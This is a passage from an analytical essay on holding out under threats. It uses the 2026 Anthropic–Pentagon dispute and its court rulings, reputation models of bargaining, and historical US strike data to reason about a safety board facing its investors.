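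At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. After the deadline, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that it would sue. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

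Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then seemed to be pursuing two policies. On 2 March he signed the memorandum that justified the designation and described Anthropic as hostile. On 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The government's case

The government mainly argued that a private company should not set limits on lawful military operations. Michael said that the military should not have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down enemy drones. Officials denied any interest in the two uses. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want weapons operating without human involvement.

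As support for this, Michael cited a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department could ask for an exception to a limit by calling the company in real time. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. A body that offers exceptions to its rule also makes itself the judge of each one, and a fixed limit might have been easier to defend.

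The department also had a practical worry about depending on Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's conclusion that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a commander might reasonably hesitate to rely on a supplier that disagrees with some lawful missions and trains each new version of the model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

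The legal fight was over penalties that went beyond ending purchases of Claude. Few people disputed the department's right to stop buying it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that cancelling a contract over unsuitable restrictions is "standard procurement practice". Anthropic had itself offered to leave.

### What the courts changed

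Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin suspended both announcements and the designation before her court. Her order did not require the department to use Claude. Before she ruled, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's announcement, telling the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

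The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation, and in April it declined to suspend it. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime purchasing, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

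The final rulings divided in the same way. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. The company could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the department tested each new version before use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation and now argued that a future version might be tampered with. Lin also thought it significant that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential only days before calling Anthropic a danger.

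On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude through training and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Disagreeing with Lin, they concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns deception and subversion and does not apply to a supplier who openly enforces restrictions. Bot Mutiny notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

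This disagreement about the cause is what matters most for other companies. If Lin is right, a company that argues its position in public gains some legal protection from retaliation, but under the majority's view it can be excluded from military supply for the refusal alone, even if its motives are sincere.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeals ruling still stood then, so Claude remained excluded from the department's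 supply chain, while the wider bans stayed blocked.

### What the refusal cost, and what rivals did

Anthropic's losses are hard to measure because the courts stopped the harshest measures within a month. Before that, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This is the company's own estimate in a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it.

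Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to Particle News. The government cited the company's rising valuation as a sign that the harm was slight, and Lin replied that the measures had been on hold. Both could be right, since Anthropic could afford the ban it actually faced but perhaps not the one Hegseth announced. In its public prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic still warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

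Rival suppliers voiced support for Anthropic but also took some of the work. The day before the deadline, employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter warning that the department was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". On deadline day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. He was also open to a deal with similar safeguards if Anthropic's fell through, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and Anthropic have until 5:01 pm to reach a deal* (2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break between Anthropic and the department. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, he apologised for the message's tone and offered the department Claude at nominal cost during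 the changeover.

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That month, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one supplier (Fortune, 2026). By then the threat was much less awkward to carry out than it had been in February, when no other supplier was ready.

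### Holding out after the threat has been carried out

Anthropic's refusal did not deter the government, but the company still did not concede once the punishment began. Before the deadline, it had to judge whether the threat was real. Afterwards, it could see much of the damage, and the main question was whether conceding would stop the punishment.

Schelling observed that a threat meant to make someone act needs a matching promise to stop once they comply. That promise was hard to believe after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again and Hegseth called the decision final. Lin concluded from the government's arguments that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic, because officials said they feared hidden changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. If Lin is right, Anthropic had little reason to give way. But Michael's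 email of 4 March suggests that a deal on new terms was still possible.

Anthropic was also able to wait because it had a fast-growing business outside the military and a court order against the widest bans. Larkfield has neither, and it depends on a single group of investors. If they stopped paying, it could not bring a free-speech claim against them, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Anthropic's experience is therefore a better guide for a company that has many customers and is in a dispute with a government than for a board in a dispute with its funders.

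Holding out also did not win Anthropic a military contract with the two limits in it. Both sides have found ways to manage without an agreement, and they could continue this way through years of appeals. Anthropic has kept the limits on its own product, but whether the military respects similar limits now depends on its agreements with other suppliers. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat.

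## A reputation for never conceding

Anyone who considers threatening Anthropic in future knows that it refused the Pentagon and kept refusing after the punishment began. A decision body may hold out even in a dispute that isn't worth winning on its own, because giving way could invite more threats. Economists found this idea plausible but struggled to derive it from rational behaviour. In 1982 two papers showed that it follows if outsiders are slightly unsure what kind of opponent they face, and later work showed that the same doubt can determine the outcome of a single long dispute.

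### Many challengers and a small doubt

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, start from Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the store can start a price war, which costs both money, or share the market. Fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest looks sensible. But in the last town nobody is left to frighten, so the store will share. The second-last rival knows that a price war in its own town couldn't change that, so it expects the store to share with it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the store never deters anyone.

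Kreps and Wilson then let the rivals suspect that the store might be a stubborn type that would never concede, perhaps because it enjoys price wars or has some hidden reason to profit from them. An ordinary store now has a motive to fight early rivals, because sharing the market even once would prove it was ordinary, and every later rival would enter.

Even a tiny suspicion that the store is stubborn can deter rivals. If a rival would gain as much from sharing a market as it would lose in a price war, it enters only when the store is at least as likely to share as to fight. Each time a rival enters and the store fights, the other rivals at least double their estimate of the chance that it is stubborn. An estimate of one in a thousand can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty. Rivals therefore stay away while more than ten towns remain, and the store keeps its reputation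 without fighting.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) describes a store that always loses money by fighting in any one market, but whose rivals think it might be following a fixed rule such as "always fight". The result is much the same. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more when its owner will use it more often and cares more about the future. A safety committee that rules on a new release every month should therefore hold out longer than a panel that meets once to judge a single product. Directors who expect to leave next year have less reason to protect a reputation.

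Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with pointing out that the reputation can survive even when rivals know the store is ordinary, as long as each rival is unsure whether the others know. A company might hear privately that a regulator would prefer to give in, and still expect a refusal because the regulator has a reputation to protect with other companies.

A reputation for never conceding is less reassuring when the challenger has a reputation too. Kreps and Wilson compare that case to the game of chicken, in which each side keeps daring the other, with only a small chance of giving in each round. If only one side will face many opponents, the other has little reason to pretend to be tough and won't fight very hard. At Larkfield, the investors are probably the side with more opponents to come. They may own stakes in dozens of companies whose boards will hear how this dispute ended, while the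 five directors may never face another ultimatum.

### One long dispute

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) apply the idea to two parties dividing a sum of money. A stubborn type always demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. An ordinary player starts by choosing a stubborn type to imitate, then either keeps imitating it or gives in. Even a small concession leads to a complete one, because it reveals that the player is ordinary, and a player known to be ordinary soon accepts the terms of an opponent who may be stubborn. Abreu and Gul prove that the dispute becomes a war of attrition whatever the order of offers, provided both sides can make them often.

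Ordinary players drop out over time and stubborn ones don't, so each day without a concession makes both sides look more stubborn. If a side concedes at a daily rate λ, the estimate that it is stubborn grows at that same rate. Starting from an initial estimate *z*, its reputation becomes complete, meaning that only a stubborn type could still be there, after

*T* = −ln(*z*) ÷ λ

days. The two reputations have to become complete on the same day. A side whose reputation would take longer must therefore catch up, and it does this by conceding at the very start with some probability. If it doesn't concede then, people immediately think it more stubborn than before.

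In Larkfield's dispute, the board concedes at a rate of 0.10 a day and the investors at 0.05. Suppose people give each side a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn. The board's reputation for stubbornness would then reach 100 per cent in 23 days, and the investors' in 46. In 23 days the investors' reputation grows by a factor of about 3.2, so it has to start at 32 per cent to reach 100 per cent when the board's does. It starts there if the investors concede at once with probability 0.68, because they then hold out in 32 of every 100 cases, and in 10 of those 32 they are stubborn.

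| Board's *z* | Days until the board's reputation is complete | Who concedes at the start | Board's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | Investors, with probability 0.68 | 79% |
| 1% | 46 | Neither | 33% |
| 0.1% | 69 | Board, with probability 0.90 | 3% |

The prizes and the daily costs are the same in every row, and only other people's opinion of the board changes. Even in the first row, nine people in ten could think that the board would eventually give way. If everybody were certain of that, the board would concede immediately.

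Costs still matter. A board with a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn is evenly matched with investors who have a 10 per cent chance, because the board concedes at twice their rate, so each day it holds out is stronger evidence of stubbornness than a day of holding out by the investors. If both sides had a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, the investors would concede at once with probability 0.90.

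With stubborn types, the safety motive also helps the board again, as expected. Without them, a larger prize hurt the board because it made the investors concede more slowly. Slow concession now puts the investors at a disadvantage, because holding out does little to show that they are stubborn. With its prize doubled to $120 million and a *z* of 1 per cent, the board's chance of winning rises from 33 per cent to about 75 per cent.

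So a board's reputation can outweigh a disadvantage in costs even when others think it will probably yield, but they may have to see a large chance that it never will. If each day cost the board $12 million instead of $3 million, its original prize of $60 million would cover only five days of dispute, against the investors' ten. To avoid having to concede at the start, the board would then need a *z* of 32 per cent if the investors' *z* were 10 per cent, or 10 per cent if theirs were 1 per cent. A poorly funded board benefits most from its reputation when its opponents seem flexible.

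Nobody can measure *z* for a real board, which is a serious weakness. Lowering *z* from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent cuts the board's chances from one in three to one in thirty, yet no investor could tell those two estimates apart. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result by choosing the initial doubts cleverly, and admitted that game theory provides no way to determine which doubts are right. The direction of these effects is probably more reliable than the figures.

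Abreu and Gul's model also implies that a side becomes stronger by demanding less. In their version, money is worth less later, so an opponent loses more each day by refusing a generous offer than by refusing a poor one. Demanding less wouldn't help Larkfield's board against investors whose daily losses are the same under any terms. It could help against investors who are mainly impatient for a payout, in which case a board that asked for four months might do better than one that asked for six.

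### Why outsiders might think a safety body would never yield

Any board can announce that it will never give way, so outsiders need evidence of a kind that ordinary boards rarely have. One example is that the directors own no shares. A director's past resignation from a good job over a similar question is probably stronger evidence. A rule that directors may consider only the mission, like the one at OpenAI, could also raise *z* if outsiders expect the directors to follow it when money runs short.

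Safety bodies have an advantage here because many people think no amount of money justifies some harms. An investor can easily believe that a director would refuse to release a product known to injure people, whatever the cost, but would find it harder to believe that a director holding out for a better share price would never give in. Fear of a careless successor weakens this advantage, because directors who talk about what a rival would do after a collapse show that they weigh consequences and might be persuaded.

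Past behaviour is the most obvious evidence, but it can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and, in the same month, refused the Pentagon's terms. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single concession proves that a player is ordinary. They acknowledge that they built the model that way, and add that a reputation seems to be powerful because it is fragile. Real observers might decide that pausing development and accepting the Pentagon's terms were issues with little in common. In Milgrom and Roberts' model, players who follow fixed rules repeat their past behaviour only in similar circumstances, so observers could think a company immovable on military uses of its product but quite flexible about when to release the next one.

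A group's voting rule also affects how likely it is to be unyielding. Larkfield's directors decide by majority, so the board is unyielding only if at least three of the five are. If each director independently had a 10 per cent chance of being unyielding, the board's *z* would be 0.9 per cent. If early release needed four votes, two unyielding directors could block it, and *z* would be 8 per cent. If it needed all five, *z* would be 41 per cent, and the investors would concede at once with probability 0.84. In practice directors persuade one another, so their positions aren't independent, and investors who own most of the shares may be able to replace the unyielding ones. Still, when early release needs more votes, a board can look very hard to move even if each director seems reasonable.

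Such a rule also makes it more likely that both sides really are stubborn. If the investors have a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, the chance that both sides are is about 4 per cent under the unanimity rule, compared with 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent) if the board's chance is also 10 per cent. Abreu and Gul treat the loss from such a deadlock as minor compared with the cost of delay, because most disputes in their model end in agreement after an expensive wait. For Larkfield, a deadlock would be ruinous. By day 23 everyone would know that neither side would concede, the board would have lost $69 million and the investors $92 million, and the dispute would continue until the reserves ran out or an outsider such as a court or a buyer stepped in. A truly stubborn board accepts that outcome, but an ordinary board that imitates one is counting on the investors not to be stubborn.

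### How real bargainers behave

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. They introduced stubborn types with fixed demands to see whether the other participants would copy them. Many did, as the theory predicts, but some opened with a modest demand that gave the stubborn type what it asked for. Participants also made aggressive demands too often and stayed in conflicts longer than the model predicts, whereas Hörisch and Kirchkamp's participants, who faced no introduced stubborn types, gave up early.

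The stubborn types themselves might explain the difference. Once people know that some bargainers never concede, they have a reason to pose as one, and perhaps too many try it. The experiment is good evidence that people imitate stubbornness when they know it exists, but weaker evidence about a boardroom, where nobody has planted a stubborn director for the others to copy and the investors have to guess whether there is one.

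Evidence from labour disputes only partly supports the theory. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise field studies of union contracts, which found that strikes become more common and longer as private information becomes more uncertain, as the theory predicts. But the studies also found more compromise than war-of-attrition models predict, and one side rarely conceded completely. Real negotiators evidently can make a softer offer without surrendering everything soon afterwards. This may be because real stubborn types are less rigid than the model's. A director might refuse to release a dangerous product but be willing to discuss the date, the price or the list of first customers, so an offer on those points wouldn't reveal whether the director would give in on the release itself.

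### Whether holding out deters the next threat

If reputations work as these models suggest, a body that holds out through one dispute should face fewer later on. Labour contracts offer a way to check this, because the same employer and union negotiate again every few years. *Longitudinal Analysis of Strike Activity* (Card, 1987) followed 253 pairs of employers and unions in the United States, nearly all in manufacturing, through 2,543 contracts between 1955 and 1979. The main analysis used each pair's last six negotiations.

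Strikes followed 13.9 per cent of negotiations when the previous negotiation had ended peacefully. The figure was 40 per cent after a strike of a week or less, 47.5 per cent after one of eight to fourteen days, and between 18.5 and 24.4 per cent after longer strikes. These raw figures are misleading because some pairs of employers and unions have frequent strikes whatever happened last time. Once Card adjusted for lasting differences between pairs, a new strike was about 10 percentage points more likely after a strike of two weeks or less than after a peaceful settlement, and 5 to 7 points less likely after a longer one.

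The two effects nearly cancel, so whether there had been a previous strike predicted almost nothing. The increase after short strikes is fairly certain, although it is based on only 75 negotiations. The decrease after long strikes is less certain. It could be due to chance in Card's simpler estimates, but it became larger and clearer when Card also allowed for differences between industries. Card found a similar pattern in more than 2,200 Canadian agreements.

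Reputation is an easy explanation. Card notes that studies from several countries found unions more likely to win short strikes than long ones. If so, in many short strikes the employer gave way quickly and the union learned that striking worked, whereas an employer that held out for a month showed that it didn't. On this reading, a decision body that resists for a few days and then concedes may be worse off next time than if it had settled at the beginning.

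But Card prefers to describe the pattern without appealing to reputation. Strikes might depend on something that a long strike uses up and a short one barely reduces, such as the union members' savings or their general discontent. Members would then be more able or more willing to strike again after a short strike than after a long one. Card could not tell these explanations apart with the available data.

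If long disputes deter because they exhaust the other side, a board is protected only until that side recovers, and nobody else is deterred. Larkfield's investors could be ready for another fight as soon as their next fund closed. If long disputes deter because they build a reputation, investors who only watched should be deterred too. A good test would check whether, at employers that deal with several unions, a long strike by one union made the others less likely to strike. Card's comparisons stay within the same employer-union pair, so they can't answer this.

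Card also counted strikes, which leaves out threats that succeed in bargaining. An employer that always gave in before the deadline would have no strikes on record. Some of the calm after long strikes could therefore come from employers who had found the last one so expensive that they now conceded early. The union's threat would have worked, but the outcome would be counted as a peaceful settlement. The number of open confrontations a safety body faced would also be a poor measure of whether anyone still expected its refusals to stand.

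Timing also limits how far the result carries over. The pairs in Card's sample negotiated roughly every two and a half years, often with some of the same people present. Disputes over control or safety can be much further apart. The supermarket chain Market Basket, for example, had one fight in 2014 and another in 2025. A board can replace most of its members in eleven years, and the new members inherit a reputation they didn't earn and may not intend to defend.

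## Who concedes in strikes

Nobody can observe a board's reputation directly, but thousands of strikes ended with a known winner. The fullest early record comes from the United States, where agents of the federal Bureau of Labor began in 1886 to trace every strike since 1881 that they could find. They visited each town, interviewed both sides, and recorded each strike's cause, its length, and the wages before and after, as Bittarello (2019) recounts in *Essays on Labor History*.

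One of the longest strikes of the period began in Ohio's Hocking Valley in June 1884, when mine owners announced a wage cut on a Friday and nearly 1,800 coal miners walked out on the Monday. The owners were short of orders that summer and did not think the miners could last long, so they waited for two weeks. The miners, who believed the owners meant to crush their union, stayed out for almost nine months before accepting the owners' terms on 18 March 1885. Winning was expensive for the owners too. Their replacement workers dug less than half the usual amount of coal, and according to the account that Geraghty and Wiseman cite, the owners made no profit from it.

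### Strikes with a winner and a loser

Card and Olson (1992), in *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes*, studied some 2,000 of these disputes. Most ended with the workers either winning a significant raise or shorter hours, or going back on the old terms. Card and Olson called such outcomes "winner-take-all" in the published version (1995). Geraghty and Wiseman's counts imply that workers won about half of the strikes for a raise and about 40 per cent of those against a cut.

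In about 52 per cent of the same wage strikes, the side that wanted to change the wage succeeded, whether workers were seeking a raise or employers were imposing a cut. Larkfield's board is defending the existing position, which Schelling thought easier than forcing someone else to move. In these strikes, defending it seems to have been no great advantage once a fight had started. But workers tend to demand raises when business is good and employers tend to cut wages when it is bad, so each side probably chose moments that favoured it. The record also leaves out demands that looked hopeless, because they never led to a strike.

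Card and Olson found that workers did much worse in long strikes, because their chance of winning fell as a strike went on. In Geraghty and Wiseman's sample, the median successful strike for a raise lasted 7 days, and the median failed strike against a pay cut lasted 24. The most likely reason is that employers who badly needed their workers back gave way in the first few days, so an employer still resisting after a month was usually one that could afford to. Meanwhile, the workers were using up their savings. Workers in a long strike would not necessarily have done better by stopping sooner, since giving up early also meant losing.

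For strikes over raises, Card and Olson also estimated how long each side would have lasted. Workers were in a stronger position when fewer of them were involved and when a union had ordered the strike. They were in a much weaker position after the Haymarket incident of May 1886, when someone threw a bomb at police during a labour rally in Chicago. Most strikers had nothing to do with the bomb, but they presumably lost public sympathy because of it. A safety board could similarly suffer from a scandal at another company's board.

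### What moved the odds

Geraghty and Wiseman tested whether the costs of a strike predicted who won it, as the war of attrition model implies when each side is unsure of the other's costs. They began with 2,113 strikes over wages and could use 1,108. They measured the prize both as the disputed change in the daily wage and as that change multiplied by the number of employees. The disputed change averaged 21 cents, and these workers earned about $1.79 a day.

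A strike should cost workers more if their wages are high or other jobs are scarce, and less if unskilled work nearby pays well or the weather is warm. It should cost the firm more if a larger share of the staff walks out or its output is worth more. Geraghty and Wiseman estimated the effects of these factors first by ordinary regression, which assumes that each effect is linear, and then by a more flexible method.

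| Change in circumstances | Expected effect on costs | Workers' chance of winning, straight-line estimate | Flexible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the staff strike instead of half | Firm's rise | +9 points | +2 points |
| Firm's yearly output is $100,000 higher | Firm's rise | +4 | +2 |
| Firm has $1,000 more capital per worker | Firm's fall (disputed) | −13 | −3 |
| Local workers are unemployed for half a month more each year | Workers' rise | −18 | −3 |
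| Unskilled work nearby pays 10 cents a day more | Workers' fall | +4 | under +1 |
| Strike starts between April and September | Workers' fall | +17 | +8 |
| Strikers' own wage is 50 cents a day higher | Workers' rise | −4 | under −1 |

Every effect is in the direction the model predicts. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, because the flexible estimates are often a small fraction of the others. Together, the variables explain only about 15 per cent of the variation in who won.

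The length of strikes also fit the theory. Strikes in which the workers' estimated chance of winning was between 40 and 60 per cent lasted about 11 days longer than more lopsided ones, and the median strike in the sample lasted 11 days. Strikes also lasted about five days longer for every extra $100 a day in disputed wages. They were about 35 days shorter in states where unions were legal, perhaps because the two sides there were fighting only about pay, not also about whether workers could bargain.

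This evidence has serious problems, and the worst is that Geraghty and Wiseman could use only strikes after which the wage changed. The Bureau's agents recorded the wages that workers received, so if workers struck for a raise and lost, there was no record of how much they had asked for and no way to measure the prize. The sample therefore includes strikes for a raise only if the workers won, and strikes against a cut only if they lost. Geraghty and Wiseman gave more weight to the defeats because the sample contains too few of them, but weighting can't separate the reason for a strike from its outcome. High unemployment might predict defeat simply because employers cut wages when unemployment is high.

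Geraghty and Wiseman assume that a fight over a 20-cent raise is like a fight over a 20-cent cut, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. As a check, they left out the prize and predicted the result of nearly all the wage strikes, including those they had dropped. Among strikes for a raise, the average predicted chance of success was 53 per cent for those the workers won and 49 per cent for those they lost. Among strikes against a cut, the averages were 45 and 38 per cent. So costs helped predict the winner among strikes of the same kind, but only slightly.

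The figures on firms are also rough. The strike reports don't name the firms, so Geraghty and Wiseman used census averages for the same industry and place. The census of manufactures left out mines, quarries and railways. For those industries and others without a clear classification, which made up 46 per cent of the sample, the researchers used averages for the area. A coal mine could therefore be assigned the capital and output of nearby factories. When they allowed for this, the effects of capital and output kept their direction but became smaller.

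The capital figure can be read in two ways. Geraghty and Wiseman reason that a firm with a lot of machinery can more easily do without its workers. But the firm also loses more by leaving expensive machinery idle. If this second effect is larger, more capital should have helped the workers win, and all three of the study's estimates would count against the war of attrition. Similarly, Larkfield's large investment in the product might let it keep going with few staff, or it might make every week without sales harder to bear.

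Bittarello also found that the source's agents sometimes split one strike across several rows, so its 5,407 rows describe only 3,902 strikes. Studies that treat the rows as separate events will seem more precise than they are. Bittarello found that the agents missed some strikes too, perhaps as many as half in certain towns. In Chicago, however, only six were missing for the first half of 1881, compared with 46 in the report.

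### Why so few strikes ended in compromise

Fewer than 9 per cent of American strikes ended in compromise between 1881 and 1885, compared with 36 per cent between 1938 and 1941. In the 1880s even asking for a compromise was risky. When brass workers struck at the Peck Brothers foundry in New Haven in 1886, a representative of the Knights of Labor, the largest workers' organisation of the time, called on the head of the manufacturers' association to discuss one. The association's head replied that the men could return only unconditionally, and the strikers surrendered later that day.

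Card and Olson suggested that many of these strikes were about whether workers could bargain collectively, which is hard to compromise on. If so, compromise should have become more common once workers had won that right. Geraghty and Wiseman found instead that compromise was 11 to 13 percentage points less likely where unions were legal or where workers had already won a strike in the same industry and place. An earlier victory is an imperfect sign that employers had accepted bargaining, but the result makes Card and Olson's explanation doubtful.

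Geraghty and Wiseman propose three causes instead, of which distrust has the most vivid examples. In 1885 a strike by the Knights forced Jay Gould's Wabash Railroad to cancel a pay cut and recognise the union. Gould soon began firing union officials, and the workers struck again in 1886 and lost. Chicago's meatpackers granted an eight-hour day in May 1886 but announced a return to ten hours in October. Courts in most states would not enforce labour agreements, so a partial victory might last only until the employer felt stronger.

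The second cause was the lack of an impartial arbitrator. American workers had little reason to see the government as neutral. State militia intervened against strikers at the Homestead steelworks in 1892, and federal troops did the same in the Pullman railway strike of 1894. Friedman argues in *Strike Success and Union Ideology* (1988) that radical French unions could win large strikes by getting state officials involved, while American unions faced a more hostile government. So an outsider with power over both sides can also change who wins.

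The third cause was that there was little to share, because prices were falling and wholesalers played competing manufacturers against one another. Geraghty and Wiseman point out that compromise was rarest in printing, the least concentrated industry they examined, at about 3 per cent of strikes. It was also fairly rare in the building trades, the most concentrated, at about 7 per cent. Several industries in between had rates of around 11 per cent. They think that printers had no surplus to divide, while employers in concentrated industries could act together and had no need to compromise. The pattern is uneven, though, and is based on only ten groups of industries.

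Compromise became more common when prices began to rise. It ended about 18 per cent of strikes in 1897–1904 and 37.5 per cent in 1916–21, when inflation was high. Prices fell again between 1922 and 1933, but compromise still ended about 27 per cent of strikes, more than twice the rate of the 1880s and early 1890s. A larger surplus therefore can't be the whole explanation. In *Conflict and compromise*, Geraghty and Wiseman (2011) attribute part of the lasting change to the First World War, when the federal government stepped in to settle strikes. They argue that this helped break employers and unions of the habit of fighting to the end, and that the habit did not fully return after the government withdrew.

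Sometimes the parties learned the same lesson without a government. After the misery of the 1884 strike, the Hocking Valley's miners and owners met in 1885 and resolved to settle wages by "friendly conferences" and arbitration. Larkfield's board and investors might do the same after one ruinous dispute, if the company survived it. Compromise is also unlikely when a company is close to running out of money, because there is little to give the other side in return for waiting.

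### Strikes as proof of what a firm can pay

As compromise became normal, a theory in which one side takes everything seemed less suitable, and many economists turned to models in which a strike reveals how much the employer can afford. Every employer has a reason to say it can't afford more, so the union doesn't take its word for it. An employer can prove its claim by enduring a strike that a richer firm would have paid to avoid.

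*Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy, 2003) gives a version with simple numbers. Suppose strikers can earn $20 a day elsewhere and the firm earns nothing while they are out. If both sides knew what a worker's labour was worth to the firm, they would split the gain from ending the strike equally. A worker whose labour is worth $80 a day would get $50, and one whose labour is worth $65 would get $42.50. The union doesn't know which kind of firm it faces, so it opens by asking for $50 under a one-year contract.

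The firm that values the work at $80 would make $30 a day per worker by accepting immediately. If it pretended to be poorer by enduring a three-month strike and then offering $42.50, it would average about $28 over the year, so it accepts. The firm that values the work at $65 would make only $15 by accepting but nearly $17 by waiting three months for the lower wage, so it waits, and the union then has good reason to believe that it is poor. The necessary wait is the difference between the two firms' valuations divided by the richer firm's gain from settling, or (80 − 65) ÷ (80 − 20), which is a quarter of the contract.

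Economists call this a signalling model, because the firm signals its finances by waiting. In a screening model, the union instead starts with a high demand and lowers it on a schedule, and richer firms accept earlier. Cramton and Tracy object to screening models because disputes disappear from them if the union can revise its offers very quickly. They object to the war of attrition because neither side can revise an offer, although a wage is one of the easiest things to split.

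At Larkfield, the investors may be unsure how serious the fault is rather than how much the company can pay. Directors who go three months without funding show that they take the fault very seriously, and the investors might then agree to a longer delay than they first offered. If the evidence can be shared, though, the board could convince them more easily by letting their own engineers examine the test results. Enduring a damaging dispute is useful as proof only when the other side can't check the facts directly, as with the directors' private views about how much risk is tolerable.

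In models where strikes reveal what a firm can pay, workers accept less after a long strike than after a short one. Geraghty and Wiseman found only a tiny effect in the 1880s, with each additional day lowering the wage after the strike by less than 0.14 cents, for strikes of up to 300 days. They calculated that an average firm would need more than sixteen months at the lower wage to recover the output it lost in one more day of striking. That calculation is shaky because it assumes that the firm produced about $240 worth of goods a day, while its 336 workers would have earned about $600 at the average wage. It also ignores the wages that a firm saves during a strike. The better evidence against these models is that both sides' costs affected the outcome and that few strikes ended in compromise. Workers would also have had no reason to boast about their endurance, as the Pittsburgh miners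 did in 1883, if the firm were the only side with something to hide.

Studies of later strikes disagree about how strikes affect wages. Cramton and Tracy report that Sheena McConnell, using American data in 1989, found that wages fell by 3 per cent for every 100 days of a strike. Over a three-year contract, a 100-day strike would then save the employer about a month's wages. The employer could gain by enduring the strike if each day of it reduced profit by less than about a third of a day's wage bill. But in *Strikes and Wages* (1988), Card tested a signalling model on a large set of union contracts and found no systematic relation between wages and strike outcomes. In the version published in 1990, on Canadian contracts, Card also found no sign that longer strikes led to lower wages.

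Part of the disagreement may come from statistical method. Strike length and wages depend on some of the same hidden conditions, so a simple comparison can mislead. Two studies from 1999, one Spanish and one Canadian, found no clear relation by ordinary regression, but when the researchers tried to correct for this problem, they found that wages fell with strike length. Cramton and Tracy add that wages needn't fall even if the theory is right. If the firm doesn't know the workers' outside earnings, wages should rise as the strike goes on, because the firm learns that the workers can manage without it. Wages can also rise if the strike is about to become more costly for the firm, for example because its stocks are running out. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves hardly any pattern in wages that could refute it.

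A more direct test is whether strikes are more common when the union is less sure about the firm's prospects. Tracy measured this uncertainty by the volatility of the firm's share price. In American negotiations from 1973 to 1977, firms with more volatile shares had more and longer strikes. A typical increase in volatility added about 8 days to strikes that lasted 50 days on average. Cramton and Tracy later found that volatility also predicted disputes in general from 1970 to 1981, but not from 1982 to 1989. In Japan, disputes were more common when there was more uncertainty about the economy as a whole, but less common when there was more uncertainty about a particular industry. These findings give some support to the idea that uncertainty causes strikes, but they are less consistent than one would expect if it were the main cause everywhere.

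### Pressure without a walkout

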